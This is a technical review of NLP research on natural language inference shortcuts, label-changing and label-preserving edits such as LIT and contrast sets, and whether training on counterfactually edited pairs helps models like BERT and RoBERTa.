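When a cue is right 90% of the time, training on the other 10% of items may not teach a model when to ignore the cue. The clearest evidence would come from two nearly identical items with different labels, because only the difference between them could explain the change in label. Gardner and colleagues argue that a random sample contains almost no such pairs.

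Their argument uses the mathematics of Boolean functions, which turn a list of yes-or-no features into a yes-or-no answer. A feature might be whether a certain word occurs. Two items are neighbors if they differ in exactly one feature. The sensitivity of a function f at an item x is the number of neighbors for which the answer is different:

s(f, x) = the number of features i for which f(x) ≠ f(xⁱ)

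Here xⁱ is x with feature i reversed. The parity function returns whether the number of yeses is even. It is as sensitive as a function can be, because reversing any feature changes its output. The majority function returns whether there are more yeses than noes, so it is sensitive only when the two counts are nearly equal.

With d binary features there are 2^d possible items, and the chance that two random items are neighbors, meaning they differ in exactly one feature, is d/2^d. A dataset the size of SNLI with only 50 features would have about 0.007 neighboring pairs on average, and language has far more than 50 features. Without such pairs, the training set doesn't show how often changing one feature changes the label, so a function that changes its label too rarely can still fit every training item.

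SNLI contains related items because each worker wrote three hypotheses with different labels for the same premise. But those hypotheses usually differ in many words. The dataset also rarely pairs one hypothesis with several similar premises that give it different labels. Even hypotheses that start with the same words, such as "Nobody is", can all have the same label because of biases in how workers wrote them. These patterns may be one reason BERT did worse on new premises than on new hypotheses.

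If several functions fit the data, the result depends on which one the learner tends to learn. Gardner and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that learners tend to learn simple functions, and that simple functions tend to have low sensitivity. Later work supports this for transformers, the type of network behind BERT and almost all current language models. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random initial settings will almost surely compute a function with at least one input where reversing any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Only about 63% of Boolean functions picked at random have such an input. In their experiments, the bias toward low sensitivity persisted after training, and the transformers learned majority but not parity.

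Noise can make the problem worse. If some features of an input are unreliable, the best guess is often less sensitive to each of them than the true function is. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports an experiment that trained transformers on noisy inputs to learn 3,200 random functions, each depending on only a few features. The more the true function's sensitivity exceeded the best guess's, the worse the transformers tended to learn it.

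These results concern strings of zeros and ones, and the proof applies only to very long strings, so they make the explanation for NLI plausible but don't prove it. BERT and RoBERTa were also trained on large amounts of ordinary text before any NLI data, and could have learned the difference between "with" and "without" from that text. That may be why they handle many label-changing edits correctly.

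Welbl and colleagues' results fit the idea that part of the problem is a lack of similar training examples with different labels. When they added questions with swapped names to BERT's training data and marked them as unanswerable, their attack's success rate fell from 54.7% to 18.9%, while BERT's overall score stayed about the same. Whether edited pairs help NLI models as much depends partly on the biases of the people or programs that edit them.

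### Is every link between a word and a label spurious?

*Competency Problems* treats any link between a single word and a label as spurious in a task that requires understanding language. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that these links are not all alike. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" are both associated with positive reviews, such as "The pizza was amazing." Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. Other reviewers may well dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine any using "amazing" as a complaint.

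Eisenstein also shows that such links don't require biased writers. If people negate one sentence in ten, whatever their opinion, and positive and negative reviews are equally common, then 90% of the reviews with "delicious" are positive. "Delicious" and "not" would both be uninformative on their own only if people negated exactly half of their positive sentences and half of their negative ones. Even then, adding or removing "not" would reverse the meaning, so a word can affect a sentence's meaning without predicting the label on its own.

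Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make a similar point about NLI with the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow." The pair is a contradiction, but without the "not" it wouldn't be. They call such a word necessary but not sufficient for the label, because removing it tends to change the label but adding it to another pair doesn't reliably produce that label. Even a perfect reader has to use the "not" to label this pair correctly. When Joshi and colleagues removed such features from a model's internal representation, the model's performance dropped significantly.

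Even if no single word predicted the label, a model could still learn shortcuts. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, yet a model can memorize the four combinations and then fail on "not very good". Balancing the combinations as well would, in the extreme, leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that some correlations are useful defaults. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about the situation should assume they are.

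Part of this disagreement is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system for sorting real film reviews should use the word "amazing", and want to exclude it only from tests of whether a machine understands how people express opinions. But the objection shows that word counts alone can't identify a shortcut, because "not" predicts contradiction both for a model that relies on the word alone and for one that works out what the word negates.

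The gap can be explained without claiming that all such links are spurious. In the formula, k is the share of items on which the cue determines the model's prediction, whether the cue came from a hurried crowd worker or from the way people normally write. A label-changing edit to the premise keeps the "not" in the hypothesis but changes what the hypothesis should be compared with. A model can still get the new label right if it uses "not" together with the premise, or if it uses "not" to choose a default label and drops that default when the premise supports a different one.

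## How much of the gap comes from the test itself?

The gap in LIT's results could come from shortcuts, flaws in the test, or both. On MNLI, RoBERTa-large lost 76 percentage points when LIT added "may" to the premise, a label-changing edit, but only 7 when it turned both sentences into it-clefts, which keep the label. Some of LIT's labels are wrong, and its label-changing edits all lead to the same label and use words that are rare in the training data. One of the edits may also add a cue. The published numbers limit how much of the gap some of these flaws can explain.

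### Wrong labels

Li and colleagues had three experts label 100 randomly chosen edited pairs. The experts agreed with the label assigned by LIT's rules for 92% of the label-preserving edits and 76% of the label-changing ones. Overall agreement was 79%, so about 80 of the 100 pairs must have had label-changing edits. The 92% comes from only about 20 pairs and could easily be off by ten points. The 76% has a margin of error of about nine points.

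A wrong label lowers the model's score only if the model's answer is actually correct. If 24% of the labels are wrong, the model's true accuracy is at most 24 points higher than its score. The table applies this limit to RoBERTa-large's results on the matched MNLI pairs, using 8 points for the label-preserving edits. All figures are percentage points.

| Edit | Loss | Most that wrong labels can explain | Loss left over |
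|---|---|---|---|
| "may" in the premise | 75.8 | 24 | 51.8 |
| future premise, past hypothesis | 87.8 | 24 | 63.8 |
| past premise, future hypothesis | 49.6 | 24 | 25.6 |
| it-cleft | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0 |
| passive | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0 |

Wrong labels could account for everything the model lost on clefts and passives, but for less than a third of its loss on "may". Even if a third of the label-changing edits had wrong labels, 42 points of its loss on "may" would remain.

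The true effect is probably close to these limits. If an edit failed to change the label, the original label is still correct, and a model that repeats its old answer will be right. Correcting the labels would then raise the model's score without showing that it can handle edits correctly.

Li and colleagues don't report agreement for each type of edit. If most of the wrong labels were on tense edits, those labels might explain nearly all of the loss with a past premise, but they would explain even less of the loss on "may".

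Some of the disagreement would probably have occurred without any edits. Workers also disagreed about some ordinary SNLI pairs. Bowman and colleagues found that chance-corrected agreement was lowest for neutral, at 0.60, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction. All of LIT's new labels are neutral, so experts might have rejected some of them even if the rules were perfect.

But the rules have exceptions. The tense rule fails when Alice has died and after other events with lasting results. If a house burned down, nobody will be cooking in its kitchen. The rule for "may" is also imperfect. In LIT's sentence "A person may be lounging in a pool," the speaker is unsure about the lounging but not about the person, so "There is a person" arguably still follows.

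The tense labels also conflict with SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Given "Alice will be driving a car" and "Alice was playing piano," a model trained on SNLI could assume a single scene, treat the tenses as loose wording and answer "contradiction". That answer is wrong under LIT's labels, although the training data support it. RoBERTa-large scored 3.6% on the tense edit after training on SNLI, and the convention may be one reason. Edits with "may" conflict less with the convention, because a tentative description and a definite one can both be about the same scene.

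### Every new label is neutral

LIT's label-changing edits always change the label to "neutral", so a model that tends not to predict "neutral" when two sentences share most of their words would do badly on all of them, even if it detected the edits.

The edits did little to make RoBERTa-large answer "neutral" more often, except when the hypothesis was in the future tense. Almost none of the original pairs were neutral, so a "neutral" answer before the edit was nearly always an error. For the "may" pairs, "neutral" answers made up at most 9.1% before the edit and 15.1% afterward. For pairs with a future premise, they went from at most 6.8% to 5.4%. Either a reluctance to answer "neutral" or a failure to notice the edit would produce these numbers.

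Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises are evidence against a general tendency to avoid the "neutral" label. RoBERTa-base did well on them when the new label was neutral, and worst when a neutral pair became an entailment. However, their edits often added several new words, so the model might still avoid "neutral" when the two sentences are nearly identical. That narrower tendency would be a shortcut based on shared words.

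Models also lose accuracy when no edit changes the label to neutral. In the contrast set by Román Jaimes, entailments become contradictions, contradictions become entailments, and neutral pairs become one or the other. ELECTRA-small probably lost about 16 points or more on the edited pairs. Losses on LIT are several times as large, although the two tests also use different models and make their edits differently.

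A test whose label-changing edits all produce the same new label can also make a model look better than it is. A model that always answered "neutral" would get all of LIT's label-changing edits right. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) found a similar effect after editing the premises of short logic problems. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, answered "uncertain" to all 30 edited problems and got 40% of them right, compared with 30% before the edits. It was always right when the edit removed support for a conclusion and always wrong when the edit added support. The larger Qwen3-1.7B got none of the first kind right and all of the second. These samples are very small, but a test with only one of these kinds of edit could have given either model a score of 0% or 100%, depending on which kind it used.

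### Rare constructions

Li and colleagues suggest that the models did badly on "may" and on mixed tenses because MNLI contains so few examples of them. They counted how often each construction occurs in the part of MNLI that LIT could edit. The table compares these counts with RoBERTa-large's losses.

| Construction | Share of sentences (%) | Loss when LIT adds it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| it-cleft | 0.227 | 6.7 |
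| "may" | 0.580 | 75.8 |
| future tense, mixed with past | 2.95 (all future sentences) | 49.6 to 87.8 |
| passive | 7.27 | 4.3 |

They also report finding no pairs that combine "passive" and future, apparently meaning past and future, since they go on to discuss the lack of mixed tenses.

It-clefts are the rarest construction and do little harm, so rarity alone can't explain the losses. A model can ignore a cleft and still get the label right, but it gets the label wrong if it ignores "may". Rarity may therefore matter only for constructions that affect the label, because a model has to learn that effect from examples. If the same proportions hold in the roughly 80,000 MNLI training pairs that LIT could edit, about 950 sentences contain "may", and even fewer are premises whose hypothesis lacks the word, as in LIT's test. BERT and RoBERTa had seen "may" very often in ordinary text before their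 NLI training, but they had little chance to learn how it changes an NLI label.

This explanation is compatible with shortcuts. A model that hasn't learned how "may" affects the label can still base its answer on the words that the two sentences share. But rare constructions can't explain every loss on label-changing edits. The crowd workers who edited SNLI for Kaushik and colleagues wrote ordinary captions, and BERT still lost 36 points on their new premises.

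### A cue in the edit itself

The two tense mismatches use the same tenses and lead to the same label, but RoBERTa-large scored 42% when the hypothesis was in the future tense and 5% when the premise was. All four models that Li and colleagues tested did better with the future hypothesis, by 27 to 37 points on the matched MNLI pairs, 14 to 23 on the mismatched MNLI pairs and 27 to 42 on SNLI.

Word counts from SNLI support the idea that a hypothesis about the future is a cue for neutral. Román Jaimes reports that 77% of the SNLI training hypotheses with "going to" are neutral, as are 75% of those with "waiting for" and 71% of those with "about to". LIT's edit usually adds "will", which isn't on the published list, so the explanation remains an inference. If it is right, the 42% overstates how well RoBERTa-large compares tenses, and the 5% is more accurate.

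It also assumes that LIT's table of examples, not the conflicting text, is right about which score belongs to which order. If the text is right, the models did better when the hypothesis was in the past tense, so a cue for the future can't be the reason. Either way, a 37-point difference between two such similar edits must come from something other than the change of label.

### What a fair comparison needs

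To isolate the effect of a label change, a test should apply edits that change the label and edits that keep it to the same original pairs, and both kinds should change about the same number of words. The new labels should be split equally among entailment, contradiction and neutral, and people who don't know the intended labels should check them. Having people take the test, as Gardner and colleagues did for four of their datasets, would also help show whether the edited items are simply harder.

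LIT could have come closer to this with the rules it already had. Putting both sentences in the future tense keeps the label, so it would test whether the models struggle with the future tense itself. Adding "may" to the hypothesis instead of the premise keeps an entailment, because if Alice is driving a car, it is also true that she may be driving one. Li and colleagues left this second edit for future work. If models did well on these edits and badly on the existing ones, the unfamiliar tense or word could not fully explain their errors.

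The number of changed words matters because any rewording can change a model's answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence in each question, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference was not statistically significant, so the changes after the gender swap may not reflect gender bias.

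In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues measured what share of the text each targeted edit changed, then had a language model paraphrase the original while changing about the same share. This matching was necessary because heavier paraphrasing changed a model's answers more often. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 100 patients' descriptions of their symptoms and asked whether the patients could manage at home. The model changed its answer in 6% of cases when paraphrases changed 5% of the text, and in 14% of cases when paraphrases changed 60%.

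Most of the effects that an earlier study had reported for patients' gender and writing style disappeared when matched paraphrases were used as the baseline. Only 5 of 120 comparisons were significant, all of them for exaggerated language and the smaller of two models. A weaker baseline, the variation in a model's answers to the same repeated prompt, would have hidden this. Of 24 effects, 14 were larger than that variation, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

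The method can still detect a large effect. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the smaller model changed 87% of its answers, 84 points more than after a paraphrase. This edit in effect changes the label, since the correct answer depends on the patient's gender. The main risk is that some paraphrases alter the meaning, which would make the baseline too high and hide real effects. The medical samples were also small.

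LIT's data allow a similar comparison, based on the accuracies and the corrected reading of the consistency figures. Of the pairs it had labeled correctly before the edit, RoBERTa-large changed its answer on 8.5% after a cleft and 5.4% after a passive, although neither edit changed the label. With "may", it switched to the correct new label on 8.9%, hardly more often than it changed its answer after a cleft. With a future premise, it switched on 1.9%, less often than after a cleft or a passive. The rate was much higher only for a past premise with a future hypothesis, at 37%, and a cue in the hypothesis may explain that.

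The edits differ in size. A cleft adds three words to each sentence, while the "may" edit changes "is driving" to "may be driving" only in the premise. If larger edits cause more accidental changes, a paraphrase matched in size to the "may" edit would cause fewer than a cleft does, and the effect of "may" might then be slightly clearer. But the difference in size can't explain the gap in accuracy, because the larger edits reduced accuracy less.

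Unfamiliar edits can make a model look too bad, but *LexFlip (2026)* illustrates the risk that familiar edits make it look too good. It tests whether programs notice changes in legal meaning, such as when the French "doit" (must) is replaced with "peut" (may). An NLI model got the best result, but the paper notes that NLI training data contain many contrasts of this type, so the model may know the form of the edits without grasping their legal effect. The paper also acknowledges that the test needs a paraphrase baseline like the one Yang and colleagues use.

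### Who checks the labels

Checking labels by hand is slow, but replacing people with language models can distort the result. Wang and colleagues compared 15 judge models with 90 people on edited news reports, film reviews and SNLI pairs. Even the best judges differed from the human count of changed labels by 23 points on average. They counted fewer changes than people did in SNLI but usually more in film reviews, so no simple correction would work for both. Models trained on the dataset being judged were among the most accurate at the ordinary task, but often the furthest from the human count.

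People can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues suspect their participants paid too much attention to inserted keywords, and agreement between participants was only moderate (kappa of 0.55).

Keeping only the edits that two judges both accept gives cleaner labels but discards many correct edits. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, tried this on 529 pairs of original and edited restaurant reviews that people had already labeled. This filter removed 84% of the failed edits, but also half of the correct ones. Of the edits it kept, 94% were correct by the human labels.

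For NLI, discarding edits that a judge rejects could bias the comparison. If the judge relies on the same shortcut as the model under test, it will often miss a change of label and reject the edit. The remaining edits would be the ones that are easy for models, so the measured gap would be too small. LIT's rules have the opposite problem because they keep every edit, including those with wrong labels.

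### Closer to a fair test

Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, avoid much of this problem by computing the labels. They translate a logic problem into formulas, change one logical operator, such as "or" to "and", and use a program to compute the new answer. A language model then rewrites the affected sentence to match. Some edits change the answer and others don't, but the changes to the text are of the same kind. Human reviewers accepted 89 of 90 sampled rewrites.

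Seven open language models were tested on FOLIO, a dataset in which the task is to decide whether a conclusion follows from several premises. Their accuracy changed by between −5.6 and +5.9 points when an edit left the answer the same, but fell by 4.7 to 29.3 points when an edit changed the answer. The average difference between these two effects was 22 points. On a second dataset, with puzzles about the order of objects, the average difference was only about 5 points, and three of the seven models did no worse when the answer changed.

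These numbers are rough because FOLIO yielded only 68 edits that kept the answer and 50 that changed it, and not all of the edits came from the same problems. Thatikonda and colleagues also point out that reaching a new answer often takes quite different reasoning, so some of the edited problems may simply be harder.

The result on FOLIO is similar to the one from CONDAQA, the reading test with edited negations, where a model's accuracy was 28 points lower when a change of scope altered the answer than when it didn't. In LIT, the losses on label-changing edits are 43 to 81 points larger than the loss on clefts. The tasks and models are too different to say exactly how much of LIT's gap comes from the test, but a large part probably comes from its choice of edits and its wrong labels.

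## Does training on edited pairs teach the task?

If models miss label changes because their training data contain few similar pairs with different labels, adding such pairs (augmentation) should help. Augmentation raises scores on edited pairs, often by a lot, but a model can also get those scores by learning patterns specific to the person or program that made the edits.

### What RoBERTa learned from LIT's edits

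Li and colleagues trained a second set of models on the ordinary MNLI data plus about 35,000 pairs edited by LIT, roughly one for every eleven ordinary pairs. The added pairs covered the five simple edits but none of the combinations. The table shows RoBERTa-large's percent accuracy on edited matched pairs.

| Edit | In the added training data? | Ordinary training | With edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
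| it-cleft | yes | 85.17 | 89.80 |
| passive | yes | 90.99 | 91.85 |
| "may" in the premise | yes | 15.13 | 99.11 |
| future premise, past hypothesis | yes | 5.43 | 99.10 |
| past premise, future hypothesis | yes | 41.98 | 99.62 |
| future/past + it-cleft | no | 6.18 | 76.06 |
| future/past + passive | no | 6.78 | 94.92 |
| past/future + it-cleft | no | 34.38 | 87.50 |
| past/future + passive | no | 32.79 | 98.36 |

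Accuracy on the ordinary matched pairs stayed at 90%, so these gains did not reduce the model's accuracy elsewhere in MNLI. The model also did well on the combinations, which were not in its training data. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned something systematic about tense.

However, the combinations are a weak test of that, because they keep the mismatched tenses and their correct label is always neutral. A model that had merely learned to answer "neutral" when one sentence has "will" and the other has "was" would also get them right. On clefts with a future premise, the four models scored lower, between 47% and 83%, and RoBERTa-base did better than RoBERTa-large. The lower scores suggest that whatever the models learned depends partly on the form of the sentence. In "It is Alice who will be driving a car," the main verb is "is", as it is in the clefted hypothesis,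 so a model that compares main verbs would find no mismatch.

Li and colleagues concede that the models may simply have memorized that "may" and mixed tenses go with neutral. The data would make that easy, because LIT added about 13,000 premises with "may", all labeled neutral, to a part of MNLI in which only about 950 sentences contained the word.

The scores are also suspiciously high. Experts accepted only 76% of LIT's labels for label-changing edits, so a model whose labels matched the experts' judgments would score about 76%. RoBERTa-large scored 99%. If the experts' sample is typical, then on at least 23% of the pairs the model gave a label that the experts would reject. It had apparently learned LIT's labeling rule, even where that rule produces wrong labels.

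Contrast consistency doesn't reveal this problem. For "may", it rose from 8.1% to 91.4%, calculated as before from accuracies and reported consistency. The model got 92.2% of the originals right, so it passed nearly every set it could have. But a model that answered ordinary pairs as before and answered "neutral" whenever the premise contained "may" would do just as well. Detecting such a model would require pairs whose premise contains "may" but whose label isn't neutral. For example, "Alice may be driving a car" entails "Alice may be driving a vehicle." Li and colleagues leave to future work whether their models rely on such rules.

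### When training and test edits have the same source

Román Jaimes avoided LIT's most obvious cue by changing only the premise of each pair, so that the same hypothesis occurs with two labels. In the edited test set, which includes the original pairs, only half of the hypotheses with "nobody is" are contradictions, compared with all of them in SNLI.

The training set had 14,631 SNLI pairs with strong cues and one edit of each. Román Jaimes first trained ELECTRA-small on SNLI as usual, then trained it further either on this set alone or on this set mixed with an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, with a new sample of ordinary pairs for each pass through the data.

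| Training | Ordinary SNLI accuracy | Accuracy on the contrast set | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| then the edited set alone | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| then the edited set and ordinary pairs | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

Training on the mixture raised consistency by 17.5 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by only one point. The share of sets where the model got exactly one of the two pairs right fell from 36% to 19%. A model that ignored the premise could not have achieved this, so the training made ELECTRA-small respond to the premise more often, at least for edits of this kind.

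How far that skill extends is unclear, because the training and test edits came from the same procedure. In both sets, a premise describes the whole scene, and no edit changes a label to neutral. A model could improve on the test just by learning these conventions. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues suggest that researchers consider making training and test edits by different processes, so that conventions learned from one set don't help with the other.

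Román Jaimes attributes the 5.3-point loss from training without ordinary pairs to forgetting. The mix of labels may also have contributed. Only a sixth of the edited set is neutral, compared with a third of SNLI, so the model may have learned to predict neutral too rarely.

### What people's edits add

The crowd workers who edited SNLI for Kaushik and colleagues produced more varied edits. Their data also allow a comparison between training sets of equal size. The table shows BERT's percent accuracy after three kinds of training.

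| Training pairs | Original pairs | New hypotheses | New premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 unedited | 77.8 | 66.1 | 44.6 |
| 1,670 unedited and their 6,660 edits | 73.5 | 69.6 | 64.6 |
| 500,000 unedited | 90.4 | 74.3 | 54.3 |

On new premises, BERT scored 20 points higher when trained with the edits than with the same number of unedited pairs, and 10 points higher than with sixty times as much unedited data. More unedited data evidently can't replace edits to the premise. The edits also weakened the cues in the hypotheses. A hypothesis-only model scored 60.2% on the originals when trained on the 8,300 unedited pairs, but only 44.0% when trained on the set with edits.

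A model might recognize edited pairs and treat them differently. To test whether edits are recognizable, Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell edited SNLI pairs from originals. It was right 65% of the time for premise edits and 70% for hypothesis edits, while always answering "edited" would have been right 67% of the time. These edits are much harder to spot than LIT's "may".

The benefit depends on which sentence the workers edited, though. After training only on pairs with new hypotheses, BERT scored 67.0% on such pairs in the test data but 47.4% on pairs with new premises. The latter score is less than 8 points above its score after training on the 1,670 originals, even though it trained on twice as many pairs.

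Kaushik and colleagues tested models on data from other sources only for sentiment analysis, where training on edited film reviews improved BERT's scores on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp texts by 4 to 5 points. Other researchers ran the corresponding test for NLI and got a less encouraging result.

### NLI data from other sources

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa-base on the same 8,300 pairs and tested it on MNLI. The model did no better than one trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. Adding the edits did help compared with training on the 1,700 originals alone, but adding an equal number of new pairs would have helped too. If writing a new pair takes a worker about as long as editing an old one, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

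Huang and colleagues suggest that edited data are less varied than ordinary data. A small edit keeps most of the original wording, so the edited set contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

On one test, which added "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, the model trained with edits did worse than the one trained on ordinary pairs and even the one trained on the 1,700 originals. The edits had probably strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, since workers often added "no" to turn an entailment into a contradiction.

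Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that contradictions made up a larger share of the hypotheses with a negation in the edited data than in the original data. Entailments likewise made up a larger share of the hypotheses that shared more than 90% of their words with the premise. The crowdworkers' edits therefore strengthened two of the best-known shortcuts in NLI, although they were meant to weaken shortcuts.

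Joshi and He also explain how an edit can teach a model to ignore features that matter. In one of their examples, the premise describes a lady next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" is an entailment, and changing "eating" to "drinking" makes it a contradiction. The word "two" now occurs once with each label, as an irrelevant word would. If all the edits change verbs, a model may learn to look only at verbs and miss a change from "two" to "three". Joshi and He prove that, for a simple linear model, training on edited data can be worse than training on unedited data when the edits cover too few of the features that determine the label.

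To test this on real edits, they sorted the crowdworkers' edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type. They trained a comparison model on 1,400 unedited SNLI pairs. The columns show accuracy on four types of edits.

| Training pairs | Words replaced | Words inserted | Quantity changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
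| Words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on one type of edit helped with that type and often hurt with others. After training on insertions, the model did 14 points worse on negation changes than after training on unedited pairs. Training on replacements of whole phrases transferred better, probably because they cover many different changes. Some of these scores varied by several points between training runs, so the small differences in the table may not mean much.

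Accuracy on MNLI also rose when Joshi and He added more types of edit while keeping the number of training pairs fixed. But collecting more edits from crowdworkers didn't add enough new types for edited data to keep up with ordinary data. Edited SNLI pairs were more useful than ordinary ones only below about 2,000 training pairs. Training on the edited set gave BERT about the same accuracy as ordinary training (60.2% and 59.7%), but it gave RoBERTa, which was pretrained on far more text, lower accuracy (70.0% and 73.8%).

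These results are consistent with the gains on new premises. The edits taught BERT to handle more pairs like the ones crowd workers produced when told to change a label with few words, but MNLI contains few such pairs. A varied sample of ordinary data better covers the many other difficulties in MNLI. MNLI also has some of the same artifacts as SNLI, so accuracy on it may understate how much a model has improved by no longer relying on them.

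### Edits written by language models

Language models can write far more edits than crowd workers, and potentially more varied ones. The results for NLI are mixed so far. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used three open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to edit pairs from XNLI, a version of MNLI in many languages. They then trained a multilingual BERT model on up to 2,400 pairs, with and without the edits.

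With English training data, adding edited pairs raised accuracy on English by 1.2 to 3.0 points but mostly lowered it on the other five languages, by as much as 5 points. With training data in all six languages, accuracy rose by 1.2 to 2.4 points on English and fell by 1.3 to 3.8 on Swahili. Even the gains may be due to the extra data rather than the edits, because adding the edited pairs doubled the number of training pairs and the study has no comparison with an equal number of new unedited pairs.

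Wang and colleagues also tested the models on SNLI pairs that people had edited. The edits should have helped most on this test, but after English training the score on English fell from 38% to between 26% and 34%. All the scores on this test are even numbers, which suggests that it has only 50 pairs. The largest drop would then be six pairs, and the starting score was barely above guessing, so the result is weak evidence of harm and no evidence of a benefit.

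The researchers blame poor edits by the language models, which sometimes copied the original or inserted a "not" that didn't produce the intended label. Wrong labels can make training data harmful. Removing copies and text in the wrong language helped, but added only 0.17 points in English, where such errors were rare.

In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) tried to improve a language model's edits by letting it revise them after feedback. They report substantial gains from training on the revised edits, both on ordinary test data and on edits made by people. But their program accepts an edit as soon as BERT gives the intended label. If that BERT model relies on "no" as a sign of contradiction, adding "no" may be enough, whether or not the hypothesis now conflicts with the premise. A model trained on the accepted edits could then learn the same shortcut. Even with feedback, the best version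 for each language model changed BERT's answer on only 59% to 66% of SNLI premises.

Other recent work uses edits that keep the label. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) describes seven kinds of edit to MNLI training pairs, including changes to word overlap, negation and length, and discards any edited pair whose label changes. Such edits can teach a model that a cue is unreliable, but they don't show it when a small change should alter the answer. Earlier experiments with synonyms found that training models only to keep their answers stable can make them miss more antonyms.

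Most of these experiments trained small classifiers. According to *COFFEQA* (2026), fine-tuning large language models on edited data has received little attention, so it is unclear whether these models would learn the task or the conventions of the edits.

### How often should an edit change the label?

*Competency Problems* offers a mathematical answer. Gardner and colleagues return to their model of biased writing, in which a writer who rejects a share r of the unwanted pairs leaves a word with its favored label in 1/(2 − r) of cases. Now suppose that somebody edits these pairs. Among the edited pairs that contain the word, let s be the share in which the edit changed the label, and e the share in which the edit added the word. The word then occurs with the favored label in a share

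[1 − r(s − es + e/2)] / (2 − r)

of the edited pairs. Their Proposition 1 states that this equals one half, so that the word no longer predicts the label, only in three cases:

- r = 0, which means there was no bias to begin with.
- e = 1, which means the word is always new. To achieve this for every word, an editor would have to remove all the old words and add all the missing ones, which is impossible with real sentences.
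- s = 1/2, which means edits change the label half of the time.

Only the third is practical. The reason is easiest to see for a word that the edits leave in place (e = 0). If no edit changes the label, the word's bias stays the same. If every edit changes the label, the bias reverses, and a word that used to signal contradiction now signals the opposite.

The proposition covers only the edited pairs, but most of the training sets above also include the originals. The table uses the same formula with r = 0.9 and adds a column for a training set that is half originals and half edits.

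| Share of edits that change the label (s) | Favored label, edited pairs only | Favored label, originals and edits together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 9% | 50% |

When the originals stay in the training data, changing the label in half of the edits removes only half of the bias. Changing it in every edit, as in Román Jaimes's training set, removes all of it, at least for words that the edits leave alone. But a model trained only on label-changing edits, without the originals, should learn the reverse of the old cue, and there is some evidence that this happens. BERT was trained only on pairs with new premises, in which each hypothesis occurred with the two labels that were wrong for the original pair and never with the right one. It scored 66.3% on such pairs but 50.6% on the original SNLI pairs, compared with 72.2% on the originals after training on half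 as many unedited pairs.

Gardner and colleagues checked the proposition on two of the 2020 contrast sets. In BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, the median word had a sensitivity (s) of 0.43, close to one half. Many words predicted the answer in the original questions, but almost none did in the edited ones. In IMDb's film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many predictive words as the originals. This also follows from the formula, because a reversed bias is as strong as the original.

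The proof assumes that words occur independently and that an edit's chance of changing the label doesn't depend on which words it changes. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that edits by people can't meet these conditions. They offer the result as a guideline that edits should change the label about half of the time, regardless of which words they change, and that dataset builders should keep checking the edited data for new artifacts.

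LIT's training data show why the second part matters. About 19,000 of the 35,000 pairs added to MNLI had "may" or mixed tenses, and the other 16,000 were clefts and passives. If nearly all of the first group changed their label, LIT changed the label in about half of the pairs, as the guideline recommends. But the type of edit determined whether the label changed, and the new label was always neutral, so the balance across the whole set did not stop "may" from becoming a cue.

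A set made up only of label-changing edits does nothing to prevent this, because any word or construction typical of the edits will be linked to the new labels. Adding unrelated label-preserving edits, such as clefts, doesn't break the link, because that requires the same word to occur with different labels. LIT could have done this by adding "may" to both sentences of some entailments, which would remain entailments. A model that had only learned to answer "neutral" to "may" would then have made mistakes in training.

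## Do large language models miss label-changing edits?

Large language models still missed some label-changing edits in studies from 2025 and 2026. The strongest seem to miss far fewer than RoBERTa-large did when LIT added "may" to a premise. Few of these studies also used label-preserving edits, so the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of edit is less certain than for the older models, most of which were small and fine-tuned on SNLI or MNLI. General-purpose models work from a prompt that describes the task, so they may depend less on the habits of one dataset's writers.

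### Edited SNLI pairs

Wang and colleagues (2025) compared model judges with people, which in effect tested the judges on label-changing edits. In one pair, the premise describes a choir singing in a church, and the hypothesis changes from "The church has cracks in the ceiling" (neutral) to "The church is completely empty and silent" (contradiction). People accepted every label change they checked, so a judge that still gave the original label had apparently missed the change.

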